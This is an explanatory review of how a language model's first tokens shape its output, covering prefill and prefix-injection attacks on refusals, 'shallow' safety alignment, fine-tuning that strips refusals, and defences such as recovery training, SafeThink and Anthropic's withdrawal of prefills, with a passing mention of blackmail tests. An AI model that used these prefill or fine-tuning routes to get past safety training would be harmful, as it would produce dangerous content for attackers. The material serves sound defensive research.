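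Yang and colleagues also took partial answers from a reasoning model, generated new continuations from the 25th and 200th tokens, and found large drops in accuracy. They conclude that branching late is harmful because the model has already committed to a path. Resampling alone can't cause these drops, because the martingale rule implies that if the partial answers are an unselected sample and the sampling settings are unchanged, the new continuations are correct as often on average as the original ones. Something else must have differed, so the experiment is weak evidence that late branches are worse.

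### Causes of the narrowing

Yang and colleagues tested why the branching factor falls by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and letting the model continue. The factor rose sharply at that point and then generally fell again, in both base and aligned models. It also fell when the prompt was a random string. Alignment therefore can't be the main cause of the decline, although it lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper. The experiment doesn't show what happens inside the model.

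Entropy per token can also rise with length instead of falling. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found this when base models of up to 72 billion parameters continued encyclopedia articles, stories and programs. Human-written text stayed about equally predictable to the same models, or became slightly more so, as it went on. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported rising entropy in much older models, including GPT-2.

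Cao and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to accumulating errors. A model occasionally picks a rare token, which gives it an unfamiliar context and makes its later predictions less certain. Yang and colleagues excluded most rare tokens by sampling only from the most probable ones that together held 90% of the probability. This probably explains much of the conflict between the results, though the tasks also differed. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning reduced entropy, as did a lower sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens.

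Aligned models may start with a low branching factor because of a few stylistic words. Yang and colleagues had a large base model write answers, with a small aligned model supplying the next word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor fell quickly afterwards, though more slowly on exam questions. The researchers suggest that alignment mainly teaches a model to begin with words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model could already produce.

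Later work points to broader changes in training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through successive training stages. They generated 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

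| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version was trained on example answers from only two other models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. A version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the diversity. Making the Think version skip its reasoning did not make its final answers more varied, so the narrowing lies in what the model learned. This doesn't refute the idea about stylistic words, since the model can still use them in its answers, but it shows that the training data strongly affects how and when diversity disappears.

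### Where the account breaks down

The mixture example works less well for models that backtrack, because their early tokens are often unreliable evidence about the final outcome. A reasoning trace may begin with a method that usually leads to answer A, then find a mistake and switch to B. Each early token might favour the first method by three to one but the final answer A by only 1.2 to one. Five such tokens raise the probability of A from 50% to 71%, compared with 99.6% in the original example. If corrections are common, traces that end in A and B can look alike until late, and the window for the final answer moves to the last effective correction.

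Li and colleagues make a related point about training. If a model learns from examples that start badly and then recover, a bad beginning no longer determines how the text ends.

Tool results cause a different problem, because they add information the model didn't generate. The theory extends to inserted text only if that text is equally likely under every kind of output and so leaves the odds unchanged. Useful tool results rarely meet this condition. Suppose an agent's plan has reached the 99.6% probability in the example, and a test then produces a result that is a thousand times more likely if the plan is wrong. The plan's probability falls to about 20%.

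Entropy measurements also show that the range of likely outputs can widen again. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, to levels above those at the start of the task. Search results raised it more than Python output, which was often just a number. Yang and colleagues gave models a plan followed by a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher when the message invalidated the plan or contained random characters than when it reported normal progress, though the difference was small in the most heavily aligned models.

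The pattern depends partly on the software that runs the agent. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared several of these programs using the same model on questions that include images. With OpenClaw, entropy peaked at the first tool call and then fell. With OpenCode, it rose over the first few calls in runs that ended with a wrong answer, peaking at about four. Higher entropy after a tool call means that more next tokens are plausible, but this may not affect the run's outcome.

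A task with several independent decisions has no single point at which the output settles. In the five-sentence test, choosing "Pirate" in the first sentence did not affect whether the fifth would contain "Pizza" or "Sushi". If all five choices were independent, each with two equally likely options, a completion from the start would have a 1 in 32 chance of reproducing the whole set, and each choice already in the text would double that chance. Li and colleagues describe such outputs as a tree in which each window narrows the set of possible texts. The number of windows can grow with the length of the text, so a long agent run may still have important choices open near its end.

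## Prefills, prefix injection and shallow safety training

When a model receives a request it should refuse, the first few words of its answer usually determine whether it refuses or complies. Anyone who controls those words can therefore influence the rest of the answer. Safety training that mainly changes how answers begin may fail when an answer begins differently.

### Supplying an opening or asking for one

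Developers create a prefill by ending their request with an assistant message instead of a user message. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference page, the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant message stops just before the letter of the answer, so the model's next token will almost certainly be a letter.

Most uses of prefills are harmless. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response* recommended starting the answer with an opening brace to get JSON without an introductory sentence. For long role-plays, it suggested starting with the character's name in brackets. In its example, without the name, a model that has played Sherlock Holmes for 50 turns drops the role and begins "As an AI assistant". Safety researchers also use prefills to test whether a model will continue misconduct, though the test is less informative if the model recognises that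 it didn't write the text.

Prefix injection is a request in the prompt that the model begin its answer with given words. The model still has to generate those words, and it can decline. The chance of a harmful answer that starts with a given opening is

P(opening | prompt) × P(harmful continuation | prompt, opening)

A prefill sets the probability of a compliant opening to 1. Suppose half of all continuations from that opening are harmful. If prefix injection gets the model to write the opening 20% of the time, 10% of attempts produce harmful answers that start this way, compared with 50% for a prefill. Safety training can counter prefix injection by making the model less likely to write the opening or less likely to continue it harmfully, but only the second change helps against a prefill.

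### How deep safety training reaches

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes a model's first few output tokens. They studied two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a base version and an aligned version. Their main test set was HEx-PHI, which contains 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and they counted only 5s as harmful.

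The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". When the researchers prefilled the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could make a model look safe just by making those opening words likely.

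To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model at every position in a set of harmful answers. They generated the answers with a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused harmful requests. For a request x and a harmful answer y, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' predictions for token k:

D_KL[ π_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

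Here π is a model's probabilities for the next token. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

Low divergence at later tokens is not conclusive, because any two models tend to agree when the next word is easy to predict. In a more direct test, the researchers prefilled the aligned Llama model's turn with the first tokens of the harmful answers and let it continue. The share of harmful answers rose from near zero without a prefill to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens. The base model reached 68.6% without a prefill, so the aligned model probably kept some resistance even after forty tokens.

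A study from February 2026 found that major open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were still vulnerable to prefills.

### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model generates itself, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

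Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but would produce the rest with certainty after that token. The whole answer has a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes any test where it writes its own opening, even though it would give the entire harmful answer to anyone who supplies the first token.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) offers a second explanation, which applies even when the training examples are complete refusals. Training on an example makes each token in it more likely by raising the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, this factor is 0.98. If a later word already has a probability of 95%, the factor is 0.05. The probabilities of later words change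 little because the base model already predicts those words once the refusal has begun.

The formal argument assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each token after some point. Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful requests with two base Llama models. In both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They regard this as a softer version of their assumption, since several wordings can express the same idea. But at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so this mechanism probably explains only part of the concentration.

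According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), early tokens also receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. This would apply to any training on text, so it can't by itself explain why a model learns to start a response with a refusal but not to return to refusing later in it.

### Training models to recover

The first remedy tested by Qi and colleagues was to add the missing examples. Each one combined a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model received the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training raised the probability of the refusal from there:

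maximise log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)

In half of the examples, k was 0, so the text was an ordinary refusal. In the other half, k was a random number from 1 to 100, so the text began with part of the harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's original answers to them to preserve its usefulness.

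The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the HEx-PHI instructions before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The last two tests involve no prefill. Optimised text in the request can make a compliant opening more likely, much as prefix injection does, and looser sampling sometimes produces one by chance. Recovery training helped in both cases, but the optimised text still worked about half as often as before. The prefill tests show recovery under favourable conditions, because the prefills closely resembled the training examples and stayed within the 100 tokens that training covered.

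The model became only slightly less useful. On a standard test of instruction following, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its share of wins fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also diverged more from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, as the researchers had intended.

Lyu and colleagues extend recovery training to any point in an answer, including points after a refusal has begun. For each harmful request, their method searches for the partial answer that the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, then trains the model to return to the refusal from there. As the model improves, the search finds new weak points. Their first version simplifies the search by choosing the worst of several randomly constructed partial answers. They report that it made models more robust to harmful text placed later in an answer and remained competitive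 against prefills.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) moves the decision instead of extending the refusal training. The model first writes an assessment, then a token that states its decision, and then the reply. After training, the divergence from the untrained model was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. *ShallowDefend* argues that this keeps the benefit of an early decision without relying on a refusal's first few words. In its tests, overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. Training made the reply harder to change in this way, but someone who can write into the model's turn still has some influence over the reply at that point.

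### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can quickly remove refusals if they depend on a few opening tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

Their second remedy limits how far those predictions can move. It multiplies the usual training signal for token t by a weight:

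wₜ = 2σ(βₜ [log π_aligned(yₜ) − log π_new(yₜ)])

Here π_new is the model during fine-tuning, both probabilities depend on the preceding text, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weight starts at 1 and falls as the new model's probability for the token rises above the original's, and it falls faster when βₜ is larger. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. If fine-tuning made a token ten times as likely, its weight would be 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 after that. Fine-tuning can therefore change most of an answer almost freely but can do little to change its opening.

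The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers after standard fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the constraint. The first three datasets are meant to remove safety training, and the others are for ordinary tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, standard → constrained | Gemma, standard → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9 → 4.6 | 81.6 → 1.9 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 → 8.1 | 83.6 → 9.1 |
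| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9 → 10.9 | 82.3 → 1.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 → 3.2 | 2.0 → 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 → 2.0 | 2.9 → 1.7 |

Llama lost some of its safety even when fine-tuned on harmless summaries, and the constraint prevented most of that loss. Performance on the ordinary tasks stayed close to standard fine-tuning, except that Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. The success of a constraint placed mainly on five tokens is further evidence that the original safety training was shallow.

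A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose this constraint, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. The Llama model given recovery training was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, although in several cases less so than the original.

### Steering the first reasoning steps

Software outside the model can also restore safe behavior by monitoring the model's reasoning and intervening. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, SafeThink, for models that reason about text and images. Training for reasoning had made some of these models less safe. On one set of harmful requests accompanied by images, attacks succeeded 69.07% of the time against the reasoning model R1-Onevision, compared with 19.13% against the model it was built from.

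SafeThink checks a model's reasoning one step at a time, where a step is a short stretch of the reasoning before an answer, not a turn in an agent run. A separate safety model scores the reasoning so far, including the new step, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, SafeThink rejects the step, adds the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model generate new candidates for the step.

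Without the phrase, choosing the safest of up to 20 alternative steps still left the score below the threshold, because the model rarely generated a safe one. Phrases such as "Wait, think again", which interrupt the reasoning but don't mention safety, also failed. The researchers chose their phrase from GPT-4's suggestions, looking for one that produced safe steps while changing the model's predictions as little as possible.

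To test how long the steering had to last, they applied it only during the first m reasoning steps in three models, each tested on a different set of attacks. The attack success rate dropped steeply as m increased from zero and levelled off at a low value by m = 3 at the latest. Two steps were often enough. Once the early reasoning had turned away from the harmful request, the later reasoning usually stayed safe without further steering.

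This experiment shows that early steering is often sufficient, but not that it works better than later steering. Steering was always allowed from the first step, so the experiment did not test the same number of interventions in the middle of the reasoning. Intervening early was also not enough by itself. Another defence started every reasoning trace with a fixed sentence about safety, but attacks still succeeded 31.75% of the time on average across five models, compared with 5.30% with SafeThink and 44.01% with no defence. SafeThink may have done better because it can check whether its intervention worked. In the blackmail tests by Macar and colleagues, where nothing checked the next step, hand-written sentences of ethical concern had little effect.

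SafeThink barely affected accuracy on a test of mathematical reasoning with images, which averaged 63.46% with it and 63.51% without. Two defences that cut the reasoning short lowered the average to about 54% and 53%. On a sample of attack prompts, SafeThink added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds to the average response time, depending on the model. Making the threshold stricter, by raising it from 0 to 0.3, reduced R1-Onevision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4% because SafeThink interrupted harmless reasoning more often. A mathematics test can't show whether SafeThink makes models needlessly refuse sensitive but legitimate questions.

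The method can only be as reliable as its safety model. In a check on one reasoning model, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the responses above the threshold to be safe. Replacing the safety model with another gave similar results. The researchers also chose their phrase using samples from the same four collections of attacks they used for evaluation, so the method may do less well against unfamiliar attacks. All six models they tested were open, and several had only 7 billion parameters.

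### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefills

A company that runs its own model can also refuse prefills. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for February 5, 2026 state that Claude Opus 4.6 does not support them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* extends this to all models from Claude 4.6 onwards. If a request ends with a partial assistant message, the server returns an error instead of a continuation.

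Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Anthropic doesn't mention safety. Developers who used prefills to get JSON can now use a feature that restricts the output to a specified structure, and those who used them to skip an introduction can ask for that in the system prompt. The guide says a clear request should now be enough for developers who used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals.

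The change prevents outsiders from directly setting the opening of a new answer. It doesn't prevent prefix injection, since users can still ask the model to begin with particular words. Developers can also still insert invented assistant messages earlier in a conversation. Older models that supported prefills still do, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which remains available with no retirement announced in Anthropic's model list.

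When an answer ends in a refusal partway through, a developer can pass the unfinished text to another Claude model, which continues it even if it normally rejects prefills. The server issues a code for this purpose, valid for five minutes. The rest of the request must match the original, and the added text must be what the first model produced, so developers can't use this exception to insert their own opening.

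Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. According to the release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer changes the temperature or similar parameters. This closes off another route that Qi and colleagues tested, although the notes give no safety reason for it.

None of these restrictions can protect a model whose weights are public. Prefills are rejected by the server's software, and people who download a model run their own. They can put any text in the assistant's turn, choose any sampling settings and remove a monitor such as SafeThink. A hosting company could block prefills for its customers, but those customers could run the same model elsewhere. Recovery training changes the weights, so its effects remain after a download. It can make a prefill less effective, but it can't stop someone from fine-tuning the model until it no longer recovers.

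## Where instructions sit in the context

A developer who can't write the start of a model's answer can still put instructions in the system prompt, near the start of the context. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, coming first gives these instructions no extra authority, but a model's training or the way it computes its output could give text near the beginning or end of the context more influence.

An instruction's position is easy to confuse with its role and with repetition. Moving an instruction from the system prompt to the end of the user's message changes both its position and its role. Adding a reminder near the end also changes the number of copies, because the original instruction stays in place.

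### How early tokens feed into later ones

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its representation, and revises it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention computes a weighted average of the representations of that token and the tokens before it. The causal mask, a fixed part of the model's design, excludes later tokens.

Over several layers, this gives early tokens a growing advantage. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace it by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. Take a text of three tokens in which each token gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. After one layer, the representation of token 3 consists of one third of each token. In the second layer, token 3 averages the three updated representations. Token 1's still contains only token 1, token 2's is half token 1,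 and token 3's is one third token 1. The share of token 1 in token 3 is now

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18, or 61%.

Token 2's share is 28%, and token 3's own share is only 11%. Neither layer gave token 1 extra weight, but token 1 reaches token 3 both directly and through token 2. Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone, and with limits on the size of the model's weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text.

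Many models also have a positional encoding that reduces the weight of distant tokens. If the weight in the example halves with each step of distance, the shares after two layers are almost equal, with slightly more for the middle token. In a formula derived by Wu and colleagues, influence peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens from the end of the text, where t is the number of layers after the first and m is the strength of the preference for recent tokens. More layers move the peak towards the beginning of the text, and a stronger preference moves it towards the end.

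The causal mask and a preference for recent tokens can thus produce a hump instead of a U. In the theory of Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, the U shape depends on a further part of the design, the residual connection. Each layer adds its result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so part of each token passes through unchanged. They describe one layer as

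R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A contains the attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the relative strength of attention. The table applies this to the three tokens. It shows how much of each token ends up in the representation of token 3, from which the model predicts the next token.

| Assumptions | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, equal attention | 33% | 33% | 33% |
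| Two layers, equal attention | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, weight halves with each step of distance | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Two layers, equal attention, λ = 0.5 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Two layers, weight falls by a fifth with each step, λ = 0.5 | 26% | 24% | 50% |

The last two rows are U-shaped because the residual connection preserves much of the final token and the first token gains from the causal mask. The middle token benefits less from each.

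Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They estimated λ separately for each layer, then measured how sensitive the model's next-token prediction was to small changes in each earlier token. The measured profiles were often U-shaped. The average distance between the theory's profiles and the measured ones was 0.09, where 0 means identical. It was 0.62 when the calculation included only attention and 0.60 when λ was fixed at one half. Most of the texts had only 256 tokens and the longest had 2,048, far shorter than the context of a long agent run.

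Training may matter as much as design. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled items followed by a new item, whose label the network had to find by matching it to one of the eight. When the match could be anywhere in the training sequences, deeper networks favoured the beginning more strongly, but no U appeared. The U appeared only when the match was always the first or last item in training. Herasimchyk and colleagues took their values of λ from trained models, so their results don't rule out a similar effect in large models.

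### Finding a fact in the middle

A U-shaped profile resembles "lost in the middle", a known weakness in which models find information less reliably in the middle of a long context than at either end. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open whether the two are connected. Their profile is an average over many texts, and a model can still weight one relevant sentence heavily wherever it appears.

Recent models show little of this weakness on simple look-ups at moderate lengths. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on facts about invented star systems, guilds and creatures, placed 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through a document. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly, so facts in the middle can't have been much harder to find. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 38% when the document was in plain text, but scored 82% to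 87% when the same facts were presented as prose, a table or a formatted list.

A model may be able to find and quote a rule in its context and still break it, so the effect of placement on compliance needs to be tested separately from retrieval.

### Separating position from role

In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (October 2026), Ni moved one paragraph between three places in a prompt and kept the rest the same. The places were the end of the system message, the top of the user message before a multiple-choice question, and a spot after the answer options. The first two are adjacent in the context but belong to messages with different roles, which Ni calls channels. The last two share a role but differ in position.

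The paragraph contained advice to choose an incorrect option, either in a single sentence or with a persuasive false argument. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, had answered all 300 questions correctly in seven screening tests, and without advice it got 0.9% wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers with the advice.

| Advice | End of system message | Top of user message | After the options |
|---|---|---|---|
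| Wrong option only | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Wrong option with a false argument | 62 | 67 | 40 |

Moving the advice from after the options to before the question lowered errors by 8 points when the advice was a bare claim and raised them by 27 points when it included an argument. Moving it from the user message to the system message lowered errors by 3 points for the bare claim and 6 points for the argument. When the advice included an argument, role therefore had a much smaller effect than position. If anything, putting bad advice in the system message slightly reduced its influence.

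The causal mask may explain part of this, because an argument can affect the representations of the question and the options only if it comes before them. Ni didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the bare claim, which did more harm when it came late. With an independently written prompt, the error rate was still about 24 points higher when the argument came before the question than when it came after the options, but the difference for the bare claim shrank to 2.5 points.

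Wording mattered about as much as position. Attributing the advice to the session's organiser or a professor instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points when the advice was a bare claim and 25 points when it came with an argument. Using a confident tone instead of a hesitant one raised it by 16 and 27 points, respectively.

A second experiment placed the model's own correct solution in different roles, using questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. After a bare wrong claim, the model gave up 28% of its correct answers when the solution was not in the context, 2% when the solution appeared as its own previous turn, and 1% when the user message quoted the same text as another participant's work. After a false argument, the figures were 40%, 21% and 16%. The content of the solution protected the answer, and Ni detected no difference between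 the two roles.

These experiments used one model with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. They varied the position of a false claim, which a good model should ignore, rather than a developer's rule, which it should obey. Models also differ greatly in how easily advice sways them. Ni cites a result by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

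### Moving a block of rules

Eliav tested placement with real instructions. Each model had to write a short essay that obeyed up to 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence and lists of required or forbidden words. A program checked every rule. The rules were in the system prompt in half of the trials and in the user message in the other half, where the system prompt was empty. They came before the essay task in both cases, so the experiment changed their role with hardly any change in position.

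With 160 rules, moving the block to the user message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The smallest of these effects may be noise. Each model wrote only 80 essays per placement, and detecting a 1.8-point effect with that sample requires treating the 160 checks within an essay as independent, even though an essay that goes wrong will often break many rules together. Gemini's figure is also hard to interpret because some of its responses contained no essay, only a fragment of its checks on the rules.

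The number of rules had a far larger effect than their placement. With ten rules, 59% to 94% of essays followed all of them, depending on the model. With 80 rules, no more than 2% of any model's essays did, wherever the rules were placed.

The order of instructions within a list appears to matter little. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave five open models 538 requests, each with up to ten instructions in random order. They found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position in the list and how often the models followed it. Instructions in the middle generally did no worse than the first or last. These lists were short, so the result doesn't rule out an effect across tens of thousands of tokens.

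Compliance still fell as the list grew. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed 88% of instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten. Elder and colleagues attribute part of the decline to instructions that are hard to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They measured how often a model failed to follow both instructions in a pair. Compliance was lower on requests with more of these conflicts, and moving an instruction up the list can't remove them.

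### Placement in agent runs

Instructions for agents can also go in tool descriptions. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open files one at a time instead of using a tool that reads them in a batch. Across 192 sessions, compliance was 26% when the instruction was in the tool description and 65%, the highest figure, when the prompt repeated it. Repeating the instruction changed the number of copies, so its advantage over the other placements doesn't show that any one place is better.

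Shin also reports that the content of the instruction explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance, about four times as much as its position (8.9%). "Content" here means how the request was framed, for example with a ban on batch reading, a deadline or an appeal to the agent's role as a senior auditor. The ratio depends on which framings and positions a researcher chooses to compare. One framing only asked the agent to check the files, and compliance with it was zero in all 60 sessions of a related experiment, which makes content look more important. Different parts of Shin's paper also attribute the two percentages to different experiments, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, are now old.

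In another of Shin's experiments, removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 75%, a larger effect than the difference between the best and worst placements. Compliance reached 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, but only 24% for a Llama model.

Better compliance doesn't always mean better results. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, built a system that writes guidelines from an agent's successes and errors and adds them to its prompt during the run. They compared several placements on 165 research tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants:

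| Place of the guidelines | Tasks solved | Errors during runs |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 32.7% | 1,714 |
| System prompt | 46.1% | 1,461 |
| User message | 41.2% | 1,000 |
| Divided between the two | 35.8% | 1,204 |

Guidelines prevented more errors in the user message than in the system prompt, but the agents solved fewer tasks. Pei and colleagues suggest that the agents followed guidelines in the user message too strictly and stopped exploring too soon. This fits the fact that agents reached their step limit 130 times with guidelines in the user message and 227 times with guidelines in the system prompt. The evidence for a real difference in success is weak, because the gap of about 5 percentage points amounts to eight tasks. The content of the guidelines may also have differed between placements, since the system writes them as it goes.

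### What placement can and cannot do

None of these experiments shows that an instruction has more effect just because it comes first. In theory, early tokens have an advantage on average, but the architecture also favours recent ones, and a passage's content can matter more than its position. Position has a clear effect when a passage can change how the model processes the material after it, as Ni's false arguments did. Developers therefore have reason to test a rule both before and after the material it concerns, using the model that will run the application.

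Role changed compliance by less than 10 points in Eliav's tests, and the direction depended on the model. But role is supposed to matter most when instructions conflict, and these experiments didn't test a developer's rule against a conflicting user request. The small effects therefore don't justify moving a security rule out of the system prompt, where it should outrank user requests.

Repeating an instruction may help, but Shin's result can't show whether the benefit comes from the second copy itself or from its better position. A fair test would compare placing both copies at the start with placing one at the start and the other near the point of action. In long sessions, where the influence of instructions can fade over many turns, the timing of the second copy could also matter.

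An instruction's placement only changes how likely the model is to follow it. If a single violation would be unacceptable, the developer needs a control outside the prompt, such as withholding the tool that makes the violation possible.

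## Earlier errors, guesses and goals that carry forward

As an agent works, its earlier output and tool results gradually fill most of the context, and the model uses this record to predict what comes next. If the record contains slips, wrong guesses or actions that break the instructions, the most likely continuation may contain more of them.

A variation on the earlier mixture example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a model has learned from careful records, with errors in 1% of entries, and careless ones, with errors in 30%. It initially assigns a 99% probability that the current record is careful, so the chance of an error in the next entry is about 1.3%. An error is 30 times as likely in a careless record, so one error raises that chance to about 8%, and two in a row raise it to 27%. A correct entry lowers the odds that the record is careless by only about 30%, so it takes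 about ten correct entries to cancel one error. A model that only continued text would behave like this, but one that worked out each answer afresh might not.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They studied it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. In the main experiments, the models answered directly, without reasoning first.

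Almost all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Long runs would often fail even with a constant error rate. If a model is right with probability p on each turn, its chance of t correct turns in a row is pᵗ, which falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p turns, or 69 turns for p = 0.99. In these runs, accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

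The decline could come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When none were wrong, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Larger models declined less in this case, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But even in these models, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt, which is stronger in larger models.

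Thinking before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models in their thinking mode were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, which may weaken its tendency to continue the existing pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

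Other remedies worked less well. Models without this training still self-conditioned when prompted to think step by step. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes while rechecking. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this is safe only in tasks where nothing older than the last total matters.

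The researchers read annotated failures on three agent tests to see whether agents also fail this way on more realistic tasks. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (an online shopping task) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). This is weak evidence, since an agent may repeat a failed search because it has found nothing better to try.

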